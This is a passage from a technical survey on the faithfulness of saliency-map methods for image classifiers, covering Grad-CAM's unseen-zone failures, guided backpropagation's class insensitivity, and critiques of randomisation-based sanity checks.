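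Part of this result comes from Grad-CAM's final ReLU. The random channel weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the expected score before the ReLU is zero everywhere. The ReLU sets negative scores to zero, which makes the average positive. The theorem therefore shows only that Grad-CAM doesn't distinguish between the halves, not that it will highlight the disconnected half for every random network. HiResCAM would always give the disconnected half a score of zero.

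The experiment matters more than results about random networks to anyone who wants to explain a trained one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG16 so that its last feature maps had 14 rows and 14 columns. They kept the first fully connected layer's weights for the bottom nine rows at zero throughout training. As a result, the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not affect the output. The network still reached 87.0% top-5 and 66.5% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 90.4% and 71.5% for the same network without this restriction. The drop was probably small because most ImageNet photographs show their subject near the centre.

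They then built two sets of 100 images, each with one image for each of 100 kinds of animal. In STACK-MIX, the top 170 rows of pixels come from one photograph and the bottom 54 from another of the same class. This leaves a visible seam, so for STACK-GEN they used an image generator to produce pictures of one animal on top of another of the same kind, then cropped them so that one animal was mostly in the unseen zone.

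Their measure is the $L^2$ norm of the map inside the unseen zone (the square root of the sum of its squared values), divided by the norm of the whole map. A faithful map would score 0%, and a uniformly bright map would score 49%, because the unseen zone covers 24% of the map and the square root of 0.24 is about 0.49.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
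| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Only HiResCAM did not highlight the unseen zone. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM did about as badly as Grad-CAM, although neither uses gradients. Ablation-CAM weights each feature map by how much the score changes when that map is set to zero. Opti-CAM searches for the weights that give the masked image the highest score. Like Grad-CAM, all three apply a single weight to a whole feature map, so better weights alone won't solve the problem.

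The images were close to a worst case, since each had a second animal of the right class in the unseen zone. Results also varied a lot from image to image, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX. The figures show that the error can be large in a fairly accurate network, but they don't measure its typical size on ordinary photographs.

### Does a cell correspond to a place in the image?

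HiResCAM had a perfect score, but its maps missed regions that the model could use. They were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% was cut off from the output. The five rows of cells that remained connected lie over roughly the top 80 pixel rows, but their values depend on the top 170. An animal's legs at pixel row 150 could therefore affect the classification, but HiResCAM would show that effect higher up or not at all. The proof covers cells in the last layer, and extending it to pixels requires a further assumption.

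Each cell in a CAM grid depends on an area of the image, called its receptive field, that is much larger than the block beneath the cell. All methods in the CAM family nevertheless enlarge the grid and lay it over the photograph as if each cell corresponded only to its own block. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that in the worst case a CAM map can completely miss the pixel responsible for the prediction.

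How much this matters depends on how strongly a cell responds to the outer parts of its receptive field. *FAME* (2026) examined face recognition networks of different depths. In the shallowest, cells mostly drew on the area beneath them, but in the deeper ones, cells at the top of the grid also drew on the centre of the face. A heat map from such a network could highlight the forehead because the cells there were responding to the eyes or nose.

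Global average pooling doesn't stop Grad-CAM from highlighting regions that the model did not use. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) removed pixels in order of their Grad-CAM scores and found that the output of two families of convolutional network fell only gradually. It concludes that the maps covered many pixels that didn't matter. One of the families was DenseNet, which normally ends in global average pooling, so the coarse grid and wide receptive fields are a more likely cause than gradient averaging.

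*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) shows the uncertainty about position in the map by spreading each cell's score over the image as a bell-shaped blob the size of the area that the cell effectively responds to. The map still can't show which pixels inside the blob mattered.

Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the detail that smooth maps lose. They computed each map's average spatial frequency, which is high for grainy maps and low for smooth ones, and called its difference from that of the plain gradient map the "explanation gap". On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the largest gap, at 0.130 (in units of $10^{-4}$), followed by guided backpropagation at 0.031. On a vision transformer, Grad-CAM's gap was 0.041 and no other method's exceeded 0.003. On a smaller convolutional network, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, had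 a slightly larger gap than Grad-CAM, at 0.104 against 0.097.

They interpret the gap as a loss of faithfulness, which is fair if the map is meant to describe the network's sensitivity to individual pixels. But the plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, and the measure ignores position. Two maps with the same level of detail would have the same gap even if they highlighted opposite corners. A Grad-CAM map from ResNet-50's last layer can split the logit exactly among its cells and still have a large gap, because a 7-by-7 grid has no fine detail. The gap is therefore evidence that Grad-CAM leaves out detail, not that it highlights the wrong region.

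### Vision transformers

The link between a cell and its place in the image is even weaker in vision transformers. These networks cut the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, a step called attention can add information from any token to any other, however far apart their patches are. Many models add a class token, which belongs to no patch, and compute the logits from it alone.

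To use Grad-CAM on a vision transformer, researchers arrange the patch tokens in a grid and treat each number in a token as a channel. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that this leaves many choices open, including the layer, the stage within the layer, and whether the weights come from the gradients of the patch tokens or the class token. They count well over 100 plausible maps for one standard model. For a photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted the surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the expected map.

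In a vision transformer, the final layer, which is the usual choice in a convolutional network, can give a nearly blank map. If only the class token goes on to the classifier, the patch tokens that leave the last layer have no effect on the logit, so their gradients are zero. Much software therefore takes the tokens from just before an attention step. Wall and colleagues reviewed 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a related method on vision transformers, and found that 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Only 26 justified their version or cited earlier work that had adapted the method to transformers. When a paper doesn't state these choices, readers can't tell which map they are looking at, or whether the researchers picked the most convincing one.

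*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) found that patch tokens preserve spatial information until the last layer, which mixes the tokens thoroughly. When the classifier received a single patch token from that layer instead of the class token, it still labelled 75.75% of the validation images correctly, averaged over all patch positions. A token from a corner of the picture therefore usually carried enough information to identify the object in the middle.

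Global average pooling makes the gradients uniform in vision transformers too. However, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found that tokens in the higher layers were less tied to their own patches in a transformer trained with such pooling than in one trained with a class token. Grad-CAM's weights can therefore be exact for the tokens even though the tokens' positions are a less reliable guide to where the evidence was in the image.

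Some background tokens are especially misleading. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that large, well-trained models discard the local content of some redundant patches and use their tokens to store information about the whole image. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced these tokens to a small set of neurons and moved them to other positions. If a map highlights such a token over a patch of empty sky, the network may have used the information stored in the token without using the sky itself.

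A study of lung cancer scans shows how hard such maps are to interpret without testing them. In *Seeing Isn't Always Believing*, Panboonyuen (2026) trained five networks on 1,190 CT slices from 110 patients: two ResNets, a DenseNet, an EfficientNet and a vision transformer. The transformer was the most accurate, at 89%. Panboonyuen defines measures of overlap with the tumour, loss of confidence when the highlighted area is hidden, and consistency between training runs, but reports no values for them. He writes in the abstract that Grad-CAM is less faithful for the transformer, but in discussing ten example images he writes that the transformer's maps located tumours most precisely. Both could be true, because a map can locate a tumour without showing what the model used, but the ten images aren't enough to establish that Grad-CAM is less faithful for the transformer.

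In the same examples, DenseNet's maps often highlighted the edges of the scan. Panboonyuen suggests that the network may have relied on artefacts there, but cells at the edge of the grid also draw on tissue further in, so the network may have used that tissue instead. Covering the edges and running the network again would help to separate the two explanations.

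## What does guided backpropagation show?

Guided backpropagation mostly shows the edges and textures that pass through a network's convolutional filters, and its maps look almost the same whichever class they are meant to explain. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, with convolutional layers that move their filters two pixels at a time, and lost no accuracy on several benchmarks. They then designed guided backpropagation to see what individual units in a network without pooling had learned to respond to.

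Zeiler and Fergus had already developed a method for this, called deconvolution. It starts from one activation, sets the others in that layer to zero, and works back through the layers to the pixels. At each max pooling step, it returns each value to the position that held the maximum for that photograph. It then sets negative values to zero and applies the layer's filters in reverse. The result looks like a small piece of the photograph that emphasises whatever contributed to the activation.

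Without max pooling, there are no positions of maxima to record, so the reconstruction doesn't depend on a particular photograph. Springenberg and colleagues got clear patterns this way for the lower layers, but not for the higher ones. They reasoned that a unit in a higher layer responds to many different-looking images, so no single pattern can represent it. Guided backpropagation gets the missing information about the photograph by recording which ReLUs were on.

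### The rule at each ReLU

Let $z$ be a ReLU's input on the way forward and $g$ the gradient that arrives from the layer above on the way back. Ordinary backpropagation passes $g$ on if $z$ is positive, and deconvolution passes it on if $g$ itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both to be positive. For four units, the rules give:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
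| Forward input $z$ | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| Incoming gradient $g$ | 2 | 5 | −3 | −1 |
| True gradient | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Deconvolution | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 3 was on, and raising its activation would lower the output. The true gradient includes this effect, but guided backpropagation drops it. Springenberg and colleagues designed it this way to exclude units that reduce the activation they wanted to visualize.

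As a result, a guided backpropagation map is not the gradient of any of the network's outputs. Springenberg and colleagues call it an "imputed version" of the gradient, but later users sometimes describe it as the actual gradient. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025), for example, defines the map as the derivative of the logit and then gives the modified rule for computing it.

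Guided backpropagation can give an input a score with the opposite sign to its gradient. Suppose two hidden units both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and the output is the first minus twice the second. For positive $x$ the output is $x - 2x = -x$, so its gradient is $-1$. Guided backpropagation drops the second unit's negative gradient and gives $+1$, which wrongly suggests that raising $x$ would raise the output.

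A network with one hidden unit and an output weight of $-1$ computes the same function, but guided backpropagation gives it a score of 0. The map therefore depends on how the network is built as well as on what it computes. Sarpong and Commey list the opposite property, implementation invariance, among the axioms they use to compare attribution methods.

### Why the map resembles the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, study an untrained network with one convolutional layer of $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. Its weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. They prove that if $N$ is large, the guided backpropagation map for every class is approximately the input image.

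The proof considers one patch of the image at a time. Let $y$ be the patch, $w_i$ the $i$-th filter, and $v_i$ the weight that connects this filter's output at this patch to the chosen logit. The patch's contribution to the map is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(v_i, 0)\; \mathbb{1}[w_i^\top y > 0]\; w_i$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. It is a sum of the filters that were on at this patch, with weights that are never negative.

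A filter is on when its dot product with the patch is positive. If the patch is $y = (1, 0)$ and the filters are $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, only the first two are on, and their average is $(1, 0)$, which equals the patch. With many random filters, the components of the "on" filters perpendicular to the patch also cancel, while the components along it are all positive, so the average points in the direction of the patch. If filters that are off count as zero, the average is $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$.

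The output weights are as likely to be negative as positive, but guided backpropagation replaces the negative ones with zero, so their average becomes $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Since the output weights and the filters are independent, the averages multiply, and the sum is approximately

$$\frac{N c^2}{2\pi} \, \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

The formula does not depend on the class. Each class has its own output weights, but once the negative weights are set to zero, the average is the same for every class.

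Finally, the method puts the patches back in place and adds them where they overlap. If the patches all have about the same length $\lVert y \rVert$, the result is proportional to the image. In real photographs their lengths vary, and the formula scales them all to the same length, so the recovered image should have more even contrast than the original.

Plain gradient maps don't recover the image, because the positive and negative output weights cancel on average and leave noise. In the small example, output weights of 1 and $-1$ for the two active filters would give a gradient of $(1, 1) - (1, -1) = (0, 2)$, at right angles to the patch. Deconvolution also gives noise in this network, because it includes the filters that were off, and the full set of random filters averages to zero. With max pooling, deconvolution no longer gives only noise. The position with the largest value in a neighbourhood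 was usually on, so returning values only to those positions has much the same effect as checking which ReLUs were on. Nie and colleagues suggest that the imperfect match between the two may explain the odd textures in deconvolution pictures.

The other condition is that each filter covers only a small patch. The number of filters needed for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to the number of values in each filter. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 values, and Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand such filters would keep the error below 0.1. A unit in a fully connected layer covers the whole image, which at 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. By the same rule, a fully connected network would need more than 5,000 times as many units.

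Their experiments on networks with random weights support this. In a convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable picture of a tabby cat, while deconvolution and the plain gradient gave noise. A sharp map therefore isn't evidence that a network has learned anything. All three methods gave noise in a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 hidden units and the image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, guided backpropagation gave a worse picture than it did in a convolutional network with 64 filters.

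### From random to trained networks

Adding depth changes the maps little as long as the weights stay random. In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and deconvolution both reproduced the fine detail of the photograph. After training, the maps still showed the cat but lost much of the background.

Nie and colleagues attribute this loss to the trained filters, which no longer point in every direction, so some patches don't activate any of them. For example, many filters in the first layer detect edges, and a smooth patch of sky may not activate them. Later layers remove more patches. The guided backpropagation map is therefore a partial recovery of the image, made up of the patches that remain.

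They also argue that this filtering is the same for every class. In a trained VGG-16, they compared the weights leading into two units of the first fully connected layer and found nearly identical histograms. They infer that every unit in that layer would give nearly the same map. The map for any class is a weighted sum of those maps with no negative weights, so if they are right, it must look the same too.

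This step is much weaker than the theorem for random networks. Two sets of weights can have identical histograms but be arranged differently, and the units would then respond to different things. The experiments are better evidence. When Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights for the convolutional layers and left the fully connected layers random, the map was almost the same as for the fully trained network. Randomising only the first convolutional layer blurred the map, while randomising only a layer in the last convolutional block left it clean. The early layers, which are furthest from the output, influenced the map most.

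They also compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The average distance between the two maps was much smaller for guided backpropagation and deconvolution than for the plain gradient, in both a random and a trained VGG-16. Guided backpropagation is therefore insensitive to the class. The plain gradient's larger distance isn't evidence that its maps are informative, because the distance was also large in the random network, where its maps are noise.

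In another test, they changed a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly did. Someone using the guided backpropagation map to find the reason for the mistake would still see a clear picture of a panda.

Nie and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of a simple edge detector, which takes the difference between each pixel and the one to its left. The results looked similar at first glance, though guided backpropagation also removed parts of the background. What remains is often the main object, so it is easy to mistake the map for an explanation. Users also rarely see the method highlight an object of the wrong class, because few ImageNet photographs contain objects of more than one class.

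### Why related methods also lose the class

Several other methods that modify backpropagation have the same weakness for a different reason. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the logit back through the network, and each unit divides its share among its inputs according to how much they contributed. One common version counts only positive contributions, as do Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop.

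Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, observe that each layer of this backward pass multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. They prove that under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form $C = c\gamma^\top$. For any vector of scores $v$ at the top of the network,

$$C v = (\gamma^\top v)\, c$$

The result is a multiple of the same vector $c$ for every $v$. Changing the class changes $v$, which only rescales the map or reverses its sign. Normalising the map for display removes the rescaling.

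The convergence can be fast. Take the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and let two classes start as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, at an angle of 90 degrees. Multiplying by $A$ gives $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, which are about 37 degrees apart. A second multiplication gives $(5, 4)$ and $(4, 5)$, about 13 degrees apart, and a third brings the angle down to about 4 degrees. Each result is a mixture of the columns of $A$ in positive amounts, so it has to lie between them, and the range of possible directions narrows at every step.

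Sixt and colleagues tested this on 200 images by comparing each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class. They measured structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical pictures. Scores were between 0.4 and 0.8 for the unaffected methods and very close to 1 for the affected ones, which included deconvolution, guided backpropagation, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop, PatternAttribution, RectGrad and the usual settings of LRP.

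The rank-one theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation because the method's rule depends on the sign of the incoming gradient, so a layer doesn't multiply every incoming vector by the same matrix. Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and colleagues' explanation instead, and say their own results agree with it.

Of the methods with modified rules, only DeepLIFT passed. It compares each unit's activation with its value on a reference input, and passes back positive and negative contributions separately. But a negative weight can carry a negative contribution into the positive stream, so the two streams mix at each layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the others, which is good evidence that negative contributions preserve the information about the class.

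The backward pass may still contain some of the lost information. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes LRP as a distribution over paths through the network. The distributions for a trained network and a partly randomised one stayed clearly different even where their heat maps looked alike. The paper also notes that researchers now use attributions to correct vision models and steer language models, so an insensitive method can do harm beyond producing a misleading picture.

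### The alignment account

Nie and colleagues explain guided backpropagation, and Sixt and colleagues mainly explain LRP and its relatives. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a single explanation for both. They define a negative filtering rule as one that drops terms from the backward pass so that the inner product of the result and the layer's activations increases. They prove that guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the positive-only version of LRP all meet this definition.

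Zheng and colleagues also find that the map approximates the image for a random network with one hidden layer, but they need only assume that the weights are equally likely to point in any direction, a result they share with Nie and colleagues. They then argue that the effect builds up in deeper networks. Once the backward signal resembles the activations of one layer, it gives more weight to strongly active units, and so resembles the activations of the layer below more closely. In VGG-16, the maps became more similar to the input as they applied the modified rules to more layers, starting from the top. The similarity was greater with random weights than with trained ones.

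They also tried to separate their account from the rank-one explanation. Replacing the weights of the top layers with random ones hardly changed the maps, but deleting most of those weights removed much of the picture. They conclude that the methods are insensitive only to top-layer changes that preserve the alignment. This usefully corrects the idea that the top layers don't matter at all, but it probably doesn't refute the theorem of Sixt and colleagues, because deleting nearly all the weights can produce columns that are zero or at right angles to each other, which the theorem excludes.

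Zheng and colleagues interpret the maps as showing the information in the image that the network uses for its decision, not importance scores. They are convincing that the maps are not importance scores, but the claim that the maps show what the network uses goes further than the evidence, since the layers after the convolutions may discard much of what reaches them. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, the details of both animals can get through the filters and appear in the map for "cat", although the dog may have lowered that logit.

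In one test, guided backpropagation maps replaced the original images as input to a small network. The network was more accurate on images for which this left the output much the same than on those for which the output changed considerably. The maps may therefore help to predict errors, but the test doesn't show which pixels supported a particular class.

### Evidence that some information survives

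Two studies from 2019 disagree with the harshest conclusions. *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) made a guided backpropagation map for each class in photographs that contained objects of several classes. The maps for different classes marked nearly the same pixels, as Nie and colleagues would expect. Before normalisation, however, the maps' average values differed by 0 to 80% of the larger average.

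A difference in average value doesn't show where the evidence is, because one map could be a brighter copy of the other. Gu and Tresp therefore divide each colour channel of each map by its total, subtract one class's map from the other's, and keep the positive part. The resulting enhanced map would be blank if the two maps differed only in brightness, but for a photograph of a sheepdog it highlighted the head. When they altered the image to fool the network, the enhanced map for the wrong class highlighted the background and parts of the body.

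They tested these maps by disturbing the highlighted pixels in altered images, which restored more of the network's accuracy than disturbing the pixels chosen by the other methods they tried. The remaining differences were therefore probably more than noise. But this information comes from comparing two classes, as in a Grad-CAM map based on probabilities, and an ordinary guided backpropagation map doesn't show it. Sixt and colleagues examined a similar subtraction for LRP and found that it did not resolve the underlying convergence.

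The other disagreement is about whether the maps depend on the network's weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reported that guided backpropagation was insensitive to them. Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues could not reproduce this in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019). On ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, they got clearly different maps from networks with random weights, normally trained networks, and networks trained to resist small malicious changes to the image.

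Considering early and late layers separately makes the two findings easier to reconcile. Sixt and colleagues found that a bug in the code for the 2018 tests had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomised. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) makes the narrower claim that the maps don't respond to the higher layers of VGG-16. This fits the experiments of Nie and colleagues, in which the trained convolutional layers shaped the map and the fully connected layers hardly affected it.

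Itazuri and colleagues accept that the maps don't depend on the class, but this didn't matter for their purpose, which was to learn how the two kinds of training change the features a network detects. The maps from the attack-resistant ResNet-50 kept strong outlines but lost fine textures, such as a dog's hair. Separate tests supported this reading. On photographs with their textures replaced, the attack-resistant network classified 11.1% correctly and the normal one 6.9%. On ordinary photographs, the normal network was more accurate, at 75.8% against 71.5%.

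## Do the maps follow the model and ignore irrelevant changes?

A saliency map that explains a network should change when the network loses what it has learned, and stay the same when nothing relevant to the answer changes. Grad-CAM and plain gradients meet the first requirement reasonably well, but guided backpropagation mostly doesn't. However, the tests behind this conclusion are a poor way to rank methods, because noise improves a method's score and even a faithful map should stay partly the same under some kinds of randomisation.

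### The randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the maps from before and after. The cascading version starts with the layer nearest the output and works back towards the input until no trained weights remain. The independent version randomises one layer at a time and keeps the others trained, to find out which layers a method depends on.

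The second test trains a new network on images whose labels have been shuffled, so it can only memorise them. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it reproduced the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images, while its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the map for a CT scan looked the same whether the network was trained on true or shuffled diagnoses, it could not be explaining the relation between scans and diagnoses.

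Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs, randomising the network in 17 steps. They also ran it on a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The label test used only these smaller networks. They compared maps using Spearman's rank correlation with and without the signs of the scores, the structural similarity index (SSIM), and the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the edges in each part of a picture.

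The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues count these methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however many layers were random. In one example, an Inception v4 network estimated children's ages from bone X-rays. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights.

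Sixt and colleagues found a bug in the code that had exaggerated this failure for the early layers, but the finding that the maps are insensitive to later layers has held up better. The label test was also less clear-cut. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them.

Grad-CAM's pass also depends on how similarity is measured. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are smooth, and smooth maps can score as similar even when their bright areas differ.

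Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave the most confusing results. In their maps for a photograph of a bird, the outline was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

Both methods multiply by the pixel values (for Integrated Gradients, by their difference from the baseline), which explains the outline. Suppose an image has four pixels, $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, where 0 is black, and two unrelated networks have gradients of $(2, -1, 3, -2)$ and $(-3, 1, -1, 4)$. Gradient times input gives $(0, 0, 3, -2)$ and $(0, 0, -1, 4)$. If we ignore the signs, both maps highlight the same two pixels and their rank correlation is 0.78, but if we keep the signs, it is $-1$. Over many random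 pairs of gradients, the signed correlation would average zero, but both maps would still be blank at the black pixels.

Integrated Gradients therefore passes only if the signs count. They should, since the sign distinguishes evidence for a class from evidence against it. But many heat maps show only absolute values, and someone looking at one would be unlikely to notice that the network was random.

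### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no model and no training data, so its output cannot explain a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared edge detector output with saliency maps for Inception v3 and found it strikingly similar to the maps from some methods, especially guided backpropagation and its variants. A bird's edges also match what a viewer expects the classifier to use, so it is easy to mistake them for an explanation.

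To see how edges can appear, they analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter $w$, a ReLU, and an output $S$ that adds up all the activations. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the ReLU at position $(i,j)$ is on and 0 if it is off. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{(p,q)\,\in\, N_{ij}} w_{p-i,\,q-j}\; a_{pq}$$

Here $N_{ij}$ is the 3 by 3 block of positions centred on the pixel, and $w_{0,0}$ is the filter's middle weight. The gradient depends only on which of the ReLUs at these nine positions are on. In a uniform area they are all in the same state, so the gradient is the same from one pixel to the next. At an edge the pattern changes, so the gradient changes too. This happens whether the filter is trained or random.

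In this small network, even the exact gradient looks like a drawing of edges. A resemblance to edges is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that a method ignores the model. For example, the masks in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which mark pixels sufficient for a prediction, can look like edge detection. But after the network was fully randomised, the new masks had an average correlation of only 0.278 with the originals on 100 ImageNet photographs, and the regions selected before and after hardly overlapped.

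### Dependence on the task and the network

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even a random network's map may highlight it, and a correct map for the trained network would too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that in this case the similarity of the two maps cannot be used to judge the method. ImageNet has a milder form of the same problem, because most of its photographs show one centred object.

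They describe the task as a confounder, since it determines both what the network learns and which images the experimenter tests. To correct for it, they compare trained and random networks over several tasks that could include the same image. If $E(x, M)$ is the map for image $x$ and network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random one, the effect of training is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x, M_t) - E(x, M')\big)\,\Pr(t \mid x)$$

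The original test includes only the natural task in this sum, and Yona and Greenfeld added artificial ones. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the damaged images. For an intact digit, this network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's. In another, they put a rectangle or a circle beside some of the digits and trained one network to name the digit and a second to name the added shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that each network was trained to name.

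The hardest task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples shown, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted only the relevant photograph for this network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network.

These results disprove the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of what a network has learned, but they don't answer the objection that its maps ignore the class. Each network in these experiments learned to ignore one object altogether, probably in its convolutional layers, which guided backpropagation does reflect. The case is different when a network needs to recognise both a cat and a dog in the same photograph. Yona and Greenfeld also relied on example maps and tested only two methods. They conclude more generally that the requirement,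 once tested carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between the existing methods.

How much the maps change under randomisation depends on the network as well as the task. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and smoothed versions of both on three networks that find objects in photographs. It used 15 images to score how much the maps changed. On EfficientDet-D0 all four methods scored 7, and on SSD512 all four scored 5. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and both versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5.

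They conclude that the ability to explain depends more on the detector than on the method. For guided backpropagation, a simpler reason is that EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so the method's special rule never applies and it computes the ordinary gradient. Faster R-CNN also exposed a weakness in SSIM. The maps from the randomised Faster R-CNN had a checkerboard pattern that moved across the image, but they received high SSIM similarity scores because the pattern was alike.

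### Noise and surviving features

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) give the most thorough criticism of these tests in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them helped create layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which does badly in the tests, but their arguments don't depend on that. They began by pointing out that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods under randomisation, yet clearly better when experimenters covered the highest-scoring regions with blurred patches and measured the effect on the output.

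One reason is that the test rewards noise. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies a term for average brightness by

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the whole fraction is close to zero. A program that ignored the network and printed new random numbers every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, so part of their success may have nothing to do with the weights.

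The other reason is that cascading randomisation leaves the early layers unchanged until late in the process. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so a correct map should leave the lake dark both before and after the later layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues saw this in a VGG-16 whose later layers they had randomised.

Strong features also tend to survive randomisation. Suppose the activations in one group are at least $K$ times as large as those in another group with the same number of units, and a unit with random weights takes a weighted sum of both. If the stronger group's total is positive, the probability that the weaker group's total is at least as large is no more than $\arctan(1/K)/\pi$. For $K = 10$ this is about 3%. The strongest features in the last trained layer will therefore usually dominate the random layers above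 it. Networks with skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the new logits were still strongly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map need not have changed much.

This is a good argument against treating the method whose maps change most as the best, but it is a weaker defence of a method whose maps don't change at all. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation has any effect, and the argument about surviving features no longer applies once every layer is random.

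The distinction matters for SplitLRP, a recent method. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that SplitLRP's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original maps after the last three layers of VGG16 were randomised. The paper cites the test's shortcomings and treats it as one diagnostic among others. But those three layers turn features into class scores, and a correlation that close to 1 suggests that they have almost no effect on how the maps rank pixels.

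### Repairs and controls

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the weight test in two ways. The first version randomises the network from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, which removes much of the noise. The gradient methods lost part of their advantage, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explained some of the gap but far from all of it.

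The second version doesn't compare the two maps directly. It sorts the scores in each map into bins and computes the entropy $\xi$, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over the bins. The result is the relative increase after full randomisation:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\text{random}) - \xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})}$$

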